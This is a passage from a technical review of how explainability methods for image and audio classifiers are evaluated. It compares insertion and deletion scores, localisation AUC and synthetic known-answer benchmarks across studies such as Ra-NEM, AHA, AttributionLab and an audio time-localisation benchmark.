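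| SmoothGrad | 0.177 | 0.193 |

The first row is Kasmi and colleagues' own explainer, which assigns importance to wavelets, short wave patterns that each have a position and a scale. It reached the highest Input Fidelity without being trained on any score, but the lowest Faithfulness on Spectra. Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients on one score and lost on the other, whereas it won on both in the L-MAC comparison. Kasmi and colleagues report the median Faithfulness on Spectra instead of the mean because cutting parts out of a spectrogram may affect the classifier unpredictably.

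### What listeners preferred

Fifteen people rated L-MAC's explanations from 0 to 100. They heard nine recordings, four from the Listen-to-Interpret website and five new mixtures. They knew the predicted class and judged how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to that class. They were also asked to consider sound quality.

| Explainer | Website recordings | New mixtures |
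|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned more selectively | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| Listen-to-Interpret | 55.1 | 50.8 |

Fine-tuning, a second round of training, pushes the kept part towards the clean target sound. The more selective version applies it only where the first mask already resembles that sound. Listeners preferred both versions to plain L-MAC, but both scored worse on faithfulness. On the mixtures, fine-tuning lowered Average Increase from 60.63 to 37.62 and Input Fidelity from 0.81 to 0.70.

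The listeners were asked about plausibility, so the study cannot establish which version describes the classifier better. It also left out SHAP and Grad-CAM. In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) continue the work on the sound itself by training a decoder to output the explanation directly as a sound wave.

### SHAPE

For images, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) set out to show in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* that an explainer can get the best insertion and deletion scores with maps that people cannot read. Their explainer, SHAPE, runs the classifier on 6,000 masked copies of a picture. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell has a 0.1 probability of staying visible. A pixel's importance is the average fall in the class score over the copies that hide it.

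| Explainer | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet101 insertion | ResNet101 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.844 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.101 |
| RISE | 0.769 | 0.091 | 0.788 | 0.150 | 0.755 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.223 | 0.687 | 0.174 | 0.614 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM in all six columns and RISE in three. Chowdhury and colleagues describe most of SHAPE's maps as incomprehensible to people, with blotches scattered over the picture. They conclude that the two scores are flawed and that evaluation still needs human judgement.

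SHAPE is less of a trick than this suggests, because it is RISE in another form. RISE gives a pixel the average score $S$ of the copies that show it. If each pixel is visible with probability $p$, the average score over all copies is $p$ times the average with the pixel visible plus $1-p$ times the average with it hidden. A pixel with a higher average when visible must therefore have a lower average when hidden. SHAPE's importance works out as

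$$N=\text{constant}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,S ,$$

with the same constant for every pixel. With the same masks and enough samples, the two explainers put the pixels in exactly the same order. They differ in practice because RISE normally shows about half of the picture and SHAPE shows a tenth, so it is no surprise that their scores are similar.

The experiment shows that good insertion and deletion scores don't guarantee a readable map. It doesn't show whether they guarantee a faithful one, because SHAPE's maps look strange but aren't known to be wrong. The network may really use scattered cues, but the blotches may also come from sampling noise or from arbitrary responses to pictures that are nine tenths black.

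### Learning the order itself

Two explainers from 2026 train on the ordering of the pixels. This is hard with ordinary training, which relies on calculating how a small change in a map's values would change the score. Raising a pixel's importance from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves the order, and therefore the score, unchanged, but the score jumps if the pixel moves ahead of another.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, get round the problem with a random cutoff. Their explainer, Ra-NEM, trains as follows:

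1. A small network reads the classifier's internal representations and gives every pixel a value.
2. The program draws a random number $k$, adds random noise to the values, and keeps the $k$ highest pixels. It replaces the others with black, blur or noise.
3. The classifier runs on the result, and the network's weights change so as to raise the probability of the original top class.

Because every $k$ is equally likely, the average probability over many draws is the insertion AUC. The program treats the hard cutoff as smooth when it updates the weights, which gives it a usable gradient.

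According to its title, Ra-NEM also optimises deletion. The paper derives this claim from a rule that the areas under the insertion and deletion curves always add up to 1. The rule holds for the paper's own definition of deletion, which removes the least important pixels first, but not for the usual deletion test. Ra-NEM therefore trains on insertion with three replacement values, and any success on the usual deletion test is a by-product.

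These are the differences between insertion and deletion AUC on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Grad-SHAP is a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM:

| Explainer | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
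| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.343 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth of nine on VGG16, so training on a score does not guarantee the best result. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes marks the wrong area because it predicts the map in one pass, without testing anything on the new picture. RISE tests its masks on each picture, but in the paper's timings on ResNet50 it takes 9 seconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for Ra-NEM.

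*Learn to Rank* trains on the usual deletion test as well as on insertion. Its explainer, AHA, gives each region of a picture a fractional place in the ranking, for example 70% in second place and 30% in third, so that small changes in importance have small effects. A decoder produces the map from the picture itself, and a few optional training steps on the individual picture can then improve it. The paper compares AHA with TIS, which removes sets of patches from a transformer's input, and MDA, which searches for the best ordering separately for each picture. These are the results for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet pictures:

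| Explainer | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Average Drop | Average Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 42.3 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 | 33.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 | 4.4 |

With the extra steps, AHA wins on the two scores it trains on but loses to TIS on the other two. MDA equals plain AHA on insertion, but its Average Drop is three times as high. The conversion is explicit in this comparison, where the test rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the picture by it. Average Drop therefore depends on how brightly a map shades each region as well as on how it ranks the regions. The same may have been true for SHAP on ESC-50.

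On a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored better than AHA on insertion even after the extra steps, at 0.627 against 0.608. AHA scored clearly better on deletion, at 0.158 against 0.275, so training an explainer on both scores does not remove the trade-off between them.

### A definition or a proxy

Møller and colleagues argue that if people accept the area under these curves as what faithfulness means, optimising it directly is more principled than hoping some other rule will happen to score well. This is reasonable. Kernel SHAP also minimises an error whose solution defines the Shapley values, and people don't generally count this as cheating.

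Someone who accepts the definition still has to choose between deletion and insertion when they conflict. Even a single curve combines different questions, such as which patch is best alone and which pair is best. Suppose patch C alone gives a class score of 0.4, A or B alone gives 0.1, A and B together give 0.9, and C with either of them gives 0.45. The best single patch is C, and the best pair is A and B. The ordering with the highest insertion AUC starts with A and B, so its top patch scores only 0.1 alone. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ordering contains the best selection of every size if each best selection includes all the smaller ones. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many networks, but point out that anyone who shows a single map also assumes it.

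*Learn to Rank* calls the two scores proxies and acknowledges that they depend on the replacement value. Training an explainer on a proxy makes a high score weaker evidence of a good explanation, because training rewards anything that raises the score, including exploiting the classifier's odd responses to damaged pictures. Explainers built on another principle are not rewarded for this. To limit the problem, AHA ranks regions of varying size during training, because ranking single pixels would let it exploit artefacts that target weaknesses of the network.

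Both papers address this concern with tests that were not part of the training. Ra-NEM changed the predicted class of a ResNet50 after removing 16.8% of the picture on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE. When Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on a ConvNeXt with only noise, a replacement value the main test does not use, it scored 0.465, compared with 0.468 when trained with all three replacement values. This is good evidence that it had not merely adapted to particular replacement values. However, its lead over RISE on that network varied with the value used for scoring, from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur.

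AHA scored highest on ROAD, with a difference of 0.555 between its two removal orders, compared with 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. ROAD is fairly similar to AHA's training objective, since both remove pixels in order of importance. AHA also did well at outlining objects, which is evidence of plausibility. Its maps transferred to a related transformer with only a modest loss. *Learn to Rank* presents this as an advantage, but it may also mean that the maps partly show where the object is, regardless of the classifier.

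For a more direct test, the researchers retrained the vision transformer with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses, so that it learned to recognise the class by the circle. An AHA explainer trained on the original network at first marked the usual features of sunglasses. Its map moved towards the circle over up to five extra steps, each optimising the deletion and insertion scores on the new network. In this case, optimising the scores led the explainer to evidence the network had learned to use, but a compact circle that largely determines the decision is also about the easiest kind of evidence to find with these scores.

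## Sound clips in which the time of the event is known

A recording of a dog may come with the exact time of every bark. If nothing else helps a classifier detect dogs, a good explanation should mark the barks, and this can be checked against the known times. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) used this check to compare versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP with a third explainer. On one task, SHAP ranked best by a removal score but worst by localisation AUC.

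### Five tasks and three explainers

| Task | Classifier | Source of the times | Clips scored | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the word "little" | small network on wav2vec 2.0 features | automatic alignment with the text | 50 | little difference |
| Detect speech | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | human annotators | 71 | silence |
| Detect music | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | human annotators | 52 | silence |
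| Detect a dog | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | human annotators | 44 | silence |
| Count the kick drums | small network on wav2vec 2.0 features | known by construction | 50 | noise |

The word comes from recordings of people reading books aloud. wav2vec 2.0 is a network pre-trained on speech. The next three tasks use clips from AudioSet, a large collection with labels for 527 kinds of sound. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer was trained on this collection. For the last task, Bolaños and colleagues joined drum sounds into sequences of ten hits, each with zero to five kicks.

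All three explainers follow the same steps:

1. Cut the clip into segments of 100 milliseconds.
2. Make 3,000 altered copies. In each copy, hide blocks of one, three or five neighbouring segments until 20%, 30% or 40% of the clip is hidden. The replacement value is either silence or random noise.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the log-odds of the class it originally detected.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the log-odds from the list of hidden segments, and use it to give each segment an importance number.

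The three explainers differ only in the simple model they fit. The LIME version fits a linear regression without LIME's distance weights and penalty, which made no difference in preliminary runs. The SHAP version fits a linear regression with Kernel SHAP's weights. The third explainer fits a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort the copies by yes-or-no questions about which segments are hidden. A segment is important if questions about it account for much of the sorting. One question in a tree can depend on the answer to an earlier one, so the forest can represent interactions that a linear model misses. Its importance scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a segment is evidence for or against the class.

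The SHAP version differs considerably from standard Kernel SHAP. Bolaños and colleagues dropped the constraint that the fitted model must reproduce the classifier's score for a completely hidden clip, because the constraint made the results much worse. This is understandable, since every other copy left roughly 60% to 80% of the clip audible and the constraint tied the model to a point far from all those copies. But without the constraint, the values are no longer guaranteed to add up to a fixed total, as they are in standard SHAP.

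The weights SHAP gives the copies may also have put it at a disadvantage. A ten-second clip has 100 segments, and the standard formula gives a copy with 20 hidden segments almost 40 million times the weight of a copy with 40. If Bolaños and colleagues applied the formula directly to their copies, SHAP's regression gave almost no weight to two thirds of them, while the other two explainers used all 3,000.

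### Localisation AUC by hand

Suppose a 0.8-second clip contains a bark annotated from 0.205 to 0.450 seconds. Bolaños and colleagues count a segment as part of the event if it overlaps the annotation by more than 90 milliseconds, and as outside the event if it doesn't overlap at all. They leave out segments with an overlap of 90 milliseconds or less.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
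| Overlap with the bark (ms) | 0 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | outside | outside | event | event | left out | outside | outside | outside |
| Importance | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Two event segments and five outside segments form ten pairs. Segment 3 ranks above all five outside segments. Segment 4 ranks above segments 1, 7 and 8 but below segments 2 and 6. The event segment ranks higher in eight of the ten pairs, so the localisation AUC is 0.8. A tie would count as half a pair. An explainer's final score is its average over all clips of a task.

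### The results

The random forest came first on all five tasks, and every explainer scored well above the chance level of 0.5. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that linear models cannot adequately capture how the segments interact. This is plausible for the drums, because if the class is "three kicks", hiding one kick already makes the count wrong, so hiding a second may change little.

On the spoken-word task, all explainers scored close to 1.0, which shows that a near-perfect score is possible in practice. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the classifier needs the whole word to tell it from others. The task is of little use for choosing between explainers because it leaves almost no room for one to score higher than the rest.

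Silence was the better replacement value on the three AudioSet tasks, while noise worked better on the drums. Bolaños and colleagues suspect that the classifier explains the difference, because all three AudioSet tasks use the same one. Neither value is neutral for this type of network. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, an Audio Spectrogram Transformer gave a silent input an average probability of 0.61 for "silence" and 0.27 for "music", and gave a noise input 0.47 for "white noise". Silence still produced the better maps for music, so it is hard to predict the right replacement value from the network's response to a fully hidden clip.

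### Best by one score, worst by the other

The removal score, a version of comprehensiveness, was the fall in log-odds after hiding the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the segments. On the drums, SHAP had the best removal score but the lowest localisation AUC of the three methods.

The removal and localisation results could both be right. Suppose a sequence has three kicks, and a map marks one of them and gives everything else zero. Hiding the marked kick greatly lowers the score for "three kicks", so the map does very well on removal. Its localisation AUC is only about 0.67, because the segments of the two missed kicks tie with the background. A map can do well on removal by finding something the decision depends on, but it has to find every kick to do well on localisation AUC.

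Other results fit this account. The winner of the removal test changed with the share of segments removed, and at 20% it was the random forest with noise, which also won on localisation AUC. When the test removed as many segments as the kicks occupied, the two rankings became more alike. The same adjustment did not help on the AudioSet clips, so the number of removed segments cannot be the whole explanation.

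Bolaños and colleagues prefer localisation AUC, partly because maps that mark suppressor variables, features that help a classifier although they are unrelated to the class, can get good removal scores. They also looked at individual clips on which the two scores disagreed and found localisation AUC closer to their own judgement. This second reason is weak because they judged the maps by how well they matched the annotated events, which is what localisation AUC measures.

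### What localisation AUC assumes

Localisation AUC treats the annotation as the correct explanation. This is valid only if the classifier uses all of the event and nothing outside it.

Bolaños and colleagues doubt that classifiers use the whole event. A drum hit has most of its energy at the start, but the annotated region also covers the nearly silent end. In the bark example, suppose the classifier uses only segment 3. The correct map, which gives segment 3 all the importance, scores 0.75 because segment 4 ties with the five segments outside the annotated region. A map that wrongly divides the importance equally between segments 3 and 4 scores 1.0.

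The researchers checked whether the random forest had won by marking the silent ends of the drum hits. They cut off the end of each annotation and left the removed part out of the calculation. With only the first quarter of a second left, the best explainer scored close to 1.0 and the order of the explainers had not changed, so the silent ends did not explain the random forest's win. The check covers one artificial dataset on which the researchers knew where the useful part of each event was, and nobody knows which part of a bark or a spoken sentence to keep.

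The other assumption, that the classifier uses only the target sound, can also fail. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on AudioSet clips in which the target sound always came with a second sound. One classifier learned to detect liquids from clips that also contained a woman speaking. Its average recall was 0.85 on test clips with speech and 0.58 on clips without, so it relied on the voice. If localisation AUC were computed against the times when the liquid is heard, a map would score lower for correctly marking the speech.

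The 2025 benchmark limits this problem by scoring only clips that the classifier got right. On AudioSet, it also keeps only the half with the highest class scores. When a classifier is wrong, the evidence it used may be anywhere, and the annotation doesn't show where. But users often want an explanation because the classifier made a mistake, and the ranking may be different for mistakes.

The small number of clips also makes the average scores less precise. If localisation AUC has a standard deviation of 0.15 from clip to clip, an average over 44 clips has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. Comparisons between explainers are somewhat more precise because every explainer is scored on the same clips. The random forest's first place on all five tasks is better evidence than its lead on any one of them, although three of the tasks share a classifier.

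In a separate demonstration, Bolaños and colleagues had better evidence of what the classifier used. They trained an emotion classifier on acted speech after adding coughs to only the happy utterances. It ranked a happy utterance above a non-happy one in 94% of pairs, compared with 76% for a classifier of the same design without the coughs, so it must have used them. The random forest with silence located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. This is good evidence that the explainer can expose a false cue, but the demonstration did not include LIME or SHAP.

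### Planted disturbances

Praher and colleagues put the evidence in a trained classifier's input instead of its training data. As described earlier, they flipped a singing detector's answer with faint disturbances, and the pieces of the disturbance in LIME's top three rectangles were seldom enough to flip it on their own. Keeping the pieces in every rectangle with a positive LIME coefficient flipped the answer more often, in 44% to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. Keeping the same number of pieces, chosen by the strength of the disturbance, flipped it in 55% to 99%.

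Their most direct test used disturbances confined to a single rectangle. LIME ranked this rectangle first in fewer than half of the excerpts. That is far better than the 5% expected from a random choice among 20 rectangles, but poor given that a single known disturbance had changed the classifier's answer. LIME's fidelity score, which measures how well its linear model fits the classifier's outputs, was not a useful warning of errors, since it was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for incorrect ones.

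Some of LIME's apparent misses may be correct for the comparison that LIME makes, which differs from the experiment's. The detector reports singing when its output exceeds 0.51. Suppose an excerpt scores 0.45, mostly because of a guitar that resembles a voice, and a disturbance elsewhere adds 0.10. The disturbance raises the score past the threshold, but the guitar contributes more to the new score of 0.55. LIME compares the disturbed excerpt with copies whose rectangles contain average sound, so it should rank the guitar first. The experiment compares the disturbed excerpt with the undisturbed version, so it counts this ranking as an error.

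### Partly synthetic speech

Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, used recordings in which some stretches of speech are genuine and others synthetic. They argue that if a detector classifies such a recording as fake, the map should give more importance to the synthetic stretches.

They tested Grad-CAM, Deep SHAP, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and their own explainer, GATR, which follows the attention of a transformer from layer to layer. Their removal test replaces the top 10% to 90% of a recording with noise and measures the detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. A higher area under this curve is better. The removal tests use two collections, ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, and the last two columns use the partly synthetic recordings:

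| Explainer | Removal, ASVspoof 2019 | Removal, In-the-Wild | Share of importance on synthetic speech | Share of top-ranked moments in synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 42.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Deep SHAP | 15.44 | 39.80 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 25.75 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 32.78 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

GradientSHAP ranks first in the removal test on both collections but last on the partly synthetic recordings, much as SHAP did on the drums. Grinberg and colleagues report that it gives synthetic stretches less importance than genuine ones, with relative scores of −1.00 and 0.70, while the other three explainers give synthetic stretches more.

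Those relative scores exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers rescaled each explainer's largest value to 1 or −1. They also give the chance level. The two kinds of speech deviate from the overall average by amounts that must cancel out when weighted by duration, so a ratio of 0.70 to 1 means that about 41% of the audio was synthetic. A map with the same importance everywhere would therefore put about 0.41 of its importance on synthetic speech. GradientSHAP is just below this level and Grad-CAM just above it, so both are nearly indistinguishable from an uninformative map. Only GATR, at 0.51 in the last column, is clearly above it.

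The reference is also only approximate, and Grinberg and colleagues call their labels coarse. A detector might recognise a partly synthetic recording by the joins between real and synthetic speech, in which case a faithful map would mark narrow strips on both sides of each join.

The two versions of SHAP can also give conflicting results. On an example of genuine speech, Deep SHAP assigned most of the importance to the pauses, while GradientSHAP assigned most of it to the speech.

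### Frequency bands in machine noise

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* replaces annotated times with a measured reference, and time with frequency. The model listens for faults in 14 types of machine and gives each recording an anomaly score. The researchers divided the spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero and recorded how much the score changed. They then correlated these changes with the average importance each explainer gave to the bands:

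| Explainer | Overall rank correlation | Lowest for a machine | Highest for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

The study did not test LIME or SHAP. Grad-CAM's average combines very different results, from good agreement on a toy car to a reversed order on a toy train.

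Occlusion, the sliding-window explainer, does the same thing as the reference on a smaller scale, which the researchers acknowledge favours it. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that it would do best against an independent reference.

It is also unclear which model the reference describes. According to the outline of the method, the researchers retrained the model without each band before they measured the change. If so, the reference comes from five other models, which may have learned to rely on the remaining bands, as in ROAR. But the later formula for the change involves only masking. In that case the reference describes the explained model, but on recordings with a gap, which may not have been in its training data.

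The averaging may also inflate high values such as Occlusion's. The researchers convert each correlation $\rho$ to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, average the $z$ values and convert the result back. With only five bands, a good explainer will often match the order perfectly, which makes $z$ infinite, so the calculation needs a cap. If the cap treats a perfect match as 0.999, an explainer with a perfect match on half of the recordings and no correlation on the rest would average 0.96. The published p-values are also hard to reconcile with the correlations. A correlation of 0.595 has a p-value of 0.861, while one of 0.090 has a p-value that rounds to zero.

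### Other inputs, frequencies and overlapping sounds

An explainer can take a recording as a waveform, a spectrogram or a network's internal features. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. They trained nine copies of a speech network that differed only in their random starting point, then measured how much the top 20% of each attribution map overlapped between copies, where chance agreement is 20%.

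LIME barely beat chance in most cases when the features were 10 to 20 milliseconds long. Integrated Gradients was usually the most consistent explainer, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. Averaging the importance within each word afterwards did not help. Hiding whole words helped only in tasks that depended on particular words, such as recognising a spoken command. This is consistent with the near-perfect scores for the word "little", but suggests they may not carry over to tasks such as recognising a speaker, where the evidence is spread over the whole recording. Nine equally accurate networks can use different cues, so low agreement is not always caused by the explainer.

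A benchmark that labels only the time of an event cannot test whether a map identifies the right frequencies. Each 100-millisecond segment contains every frequency, so a map can correctly show when a dog barked without showing whether the classifier used the low growl or the high yelp. The machine-noise study cannot test timing, because each of its frequency bands runs through the whole recording. The singing experiment tested both time and frequency, but with only five time ranges and four frequency ranges.

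Overlapping sounds make events harder to locate. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) mixed one to three household sounds into ten-second clips and recorded when each one occurred. They scored maps by intersection over union, which is the time covered by both the marked and true regions divided by the time covered by either. Integrated Gradients scored 0.39, compared with 0.19 for random maps and 0.16 for loudness maps, so it did more than pick out the loudest moments.

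They also report 0.42 and 0.45 for two networks designed to detect sounds moment by moment, and conclude that Integrated Gradients comes close to them. The gap depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a moment as marked. With the best cutoff for each method, the two networks reach 0.54 and 0.65, while Integrated Gradients stays at 0.39. With a common cutoff that marks the top 20% of moments, Integrated Gradients falls to 0.34. Localisation AUC doesn't require a cutoff because it uses the whole ranking.

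A score based on time alone cannot identify which of two simultaneous sounds a classifier responded to. If a dog barks while someone speaks, the maps for "dog" and "speech" can both mark the right second, even if the classifier predicted "dog" because of the voice.

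## Images in which the right answer is known

The annotated times in sound clips show when an event occurs, but not whether the classifier used it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by setting every weight of an image network by hand. They therefore knew which pixels affected its output and could score attribution maps against those pixels. They could also check whether insertion and deletion AUC rank explainers correctly. Both scores came very close to the correct ranking on one simple task, but not on the task that most resembles ordinary image classification.

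### A network that counts colours

The main task is to name the most common colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches of different colours on a dark background. Within a patch, a coin toss decides whether each pixel shows the patch's colour or the background. The network works in three steps:

1. A detector checks every pixel for the programmed colours. For whole numbers $x$, the unit $I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1))$ gives 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Two such units can pick out one exact number, and three exact numbers (red, green and blue) define a colour.
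2. Convolutional layers count the pixels of each colour. The counts are the logits.
3. The softmax function turns the counts into probabilities.

The correct map therefore gives 1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of any other patch colour and 0 to the background.

Zhang and colleagues also imitated the way trained networks can respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar inputs. They added channels that switch on for any colour they had not programmed and feed into the counting layers at random. The background colour is (20, 20, 20) on a scale up to 255. The insertion and deletion tests used pure black, (0, 0, 0), as the replacement value, which looks almost the same to a person but triggers the random responses.

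Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME's accuracy depended heavily on the program used to divide the image into superpixels, and improved considerably with a newer segmentation model. Grad-CAM missed the pixels that count against the class, and enlarging its coarse grid blurred the map. Coarse maps also have low precision on the speckled patches. Even a map that marks exactly the winning patch, with uniform importance, has a precision of only about 0.5, because half of the patch is background.

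These are the ranks of eight explainers. IBA limits how much information passes through a hidden layer, and ExPerturb searches for a small region that preserves the output.

| Explainer | Known answer | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| IBA | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| ExPerturb | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Deep SHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
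| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Integrated Gradients scores best on both removal tests but second to last against the known answer, probably because the method and the tests use the same replacement value. In their discussion of the results, Zhang and colleagues describe the method's reference picture as pure black, the same colour the tests use, although their list of settings gives the true background. Changing the background to pure black does alter this network's output. A map that marks the background as important therefore correctly predicts the test's result, but it doesn't describe how the network handles the pictures it was built for.

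Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations with the known answer of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, and of 0.42 and 0.61 for a version of the network without the random responses. However, the correlations calculated from their published ranks are −0.36 and −0.19 for the ranks above, and 0.76 and 0.67 for the other version. All four reported figures are within 0.01 of correlations that involve Sensitivity-N, another score in the same tables, so the columns were probably mixed up.

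By either calculation, both scores do much better when the network has no random responses to unfamiliar colours. This is direct evidence that out-of-distribution inputs can spoil a ranking, though the comparison is imperfect. The known-answer ranking counts only the pixels that support the class for one network, but all relevant pixels for the other. The appendix also describes the second network once as free of the random responses and once as still prone to them.

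### The task on which the scores succeed

In a simpler task, the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. The rank correlation with the known answer was 0.94 for insertion and 0.98 for deletion. These are the best results for these scores against a known answer, but the test was an easy one for them.

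An ordinary deletion curve would not work on this task, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed one pixel at a time and counted a success whenever the output changed. Because the output changes exactly when the pixel is white, the adapted score counts how many of the top-ranked pixels belong to the known answer, which makes a conflict between the two very unlikely.

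The eleven rankings also included a random map and a constant map, which took the last two places on every score and so raised the correlations. LRP, Deep SHAP and two identical versions of Integrated Gradients tied for first place with an insertion AUC of 0.9754, so their order is arbitrary. Grad-CAM scored 0.8827 and the random map 0.4996, while LIME was not included in the comparison.

The usual scores would work better on this network than on a trained one. Its replacement value is neutral because the network ignores black pixels. In the colour task without random responses, every pixel also adds the same amount to its colour's logit whatever else is visible, so insertion and deletion have the same ideal order. Trained networks seldom have either property. Zhang and colleagues offer their networks as a sanity check that an explainer can fail, but passing it does not prove the explainer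 reliable, and the same applies to a score.

### When only the data are known

Most benchmarks with synthetic images train an ordinary network on specified pictures, and the network may not learn what the designer intended. Zhang and colleagues trained one on two pictures, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a small one near the edge. It classified both pictures correctly, but when they showed it the objects separately, its accuracy was 100% on the small objects and 50%, the chance level, on the large ones. A benchmark that counted both objects as the answer would mark down a map that correctly left out the centre. With only two training pictures, the network had little need to learn both objects. More varied pictures should help, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses everything it was meant to use.

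Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, used this kind of design to compare thirteen explainers. They placed simple shapes on three backgrounds of increasing difficulty: regular lines, a single wood texture, and textures drawn from a set of 5,640. The rule that produced the labels also determines the correct importance values. A convolutional network trained on each set made nearly perfect predictions.

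Two scores measured how close each map was to the correct one. The earth mover's distance measures how much importance has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other, so lower is better. The similarity score takes the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel and adds these up, with identical maps scoring 1.

| Explainer | Distance, lines | Distance, wood | Distance, many textures | Similarity, lines | Similarity, wood | Similarity, many textures |
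|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.256 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.823 | 0.302 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.039 |
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.202 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.245 |

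Kernel SHAP scores better than LIME in all six columns. Grad-CAM scores better than Kernel SHAP in four, with a clear lead only on the lines. All three score far worse on distance than LRP and Guided Backpropagation, which work pixel by pixel. They also score worse than both on similarity, except on the lines, where Grad-CAM scores better than Guided Backpropagation and close to LRP.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME, SHAP and RISE mostly to out-of-distribution inputs. When every training picture has the same background, covering a patch produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. A network trained on thousands of backgrounds has presumably learned to ignore them. This explanation fits the results for RISE, whose distance falls from 0.823 to 0.302 on the varied textures, and to some extent those for SHAP. It fits the LIME results less well, since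 LIME's distance hardly changes between the wood and the varied textures.

The scores probably also depend on the size of the features, since small shapes suit explainers that work pixel by pixel, and all thirteen explainers ran with default settings. Some of the similarity scores may be no better than chance. A map with equal importance everywhere would score about the share of the picture that the shapes fill, which could easily be 2% or 3%, and the study doesn't include such a map as a control.

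Guided Backpropagation's success is surprising, since it did worse than a random ordering in most of the ROAR results. Edge tracing alone cannot explain it. The method's maps may mostly trace edges, which would help with simple shapes, but it did best on pictures with textured backgrounds, which are also full of edges.

### Mosaics of several classes

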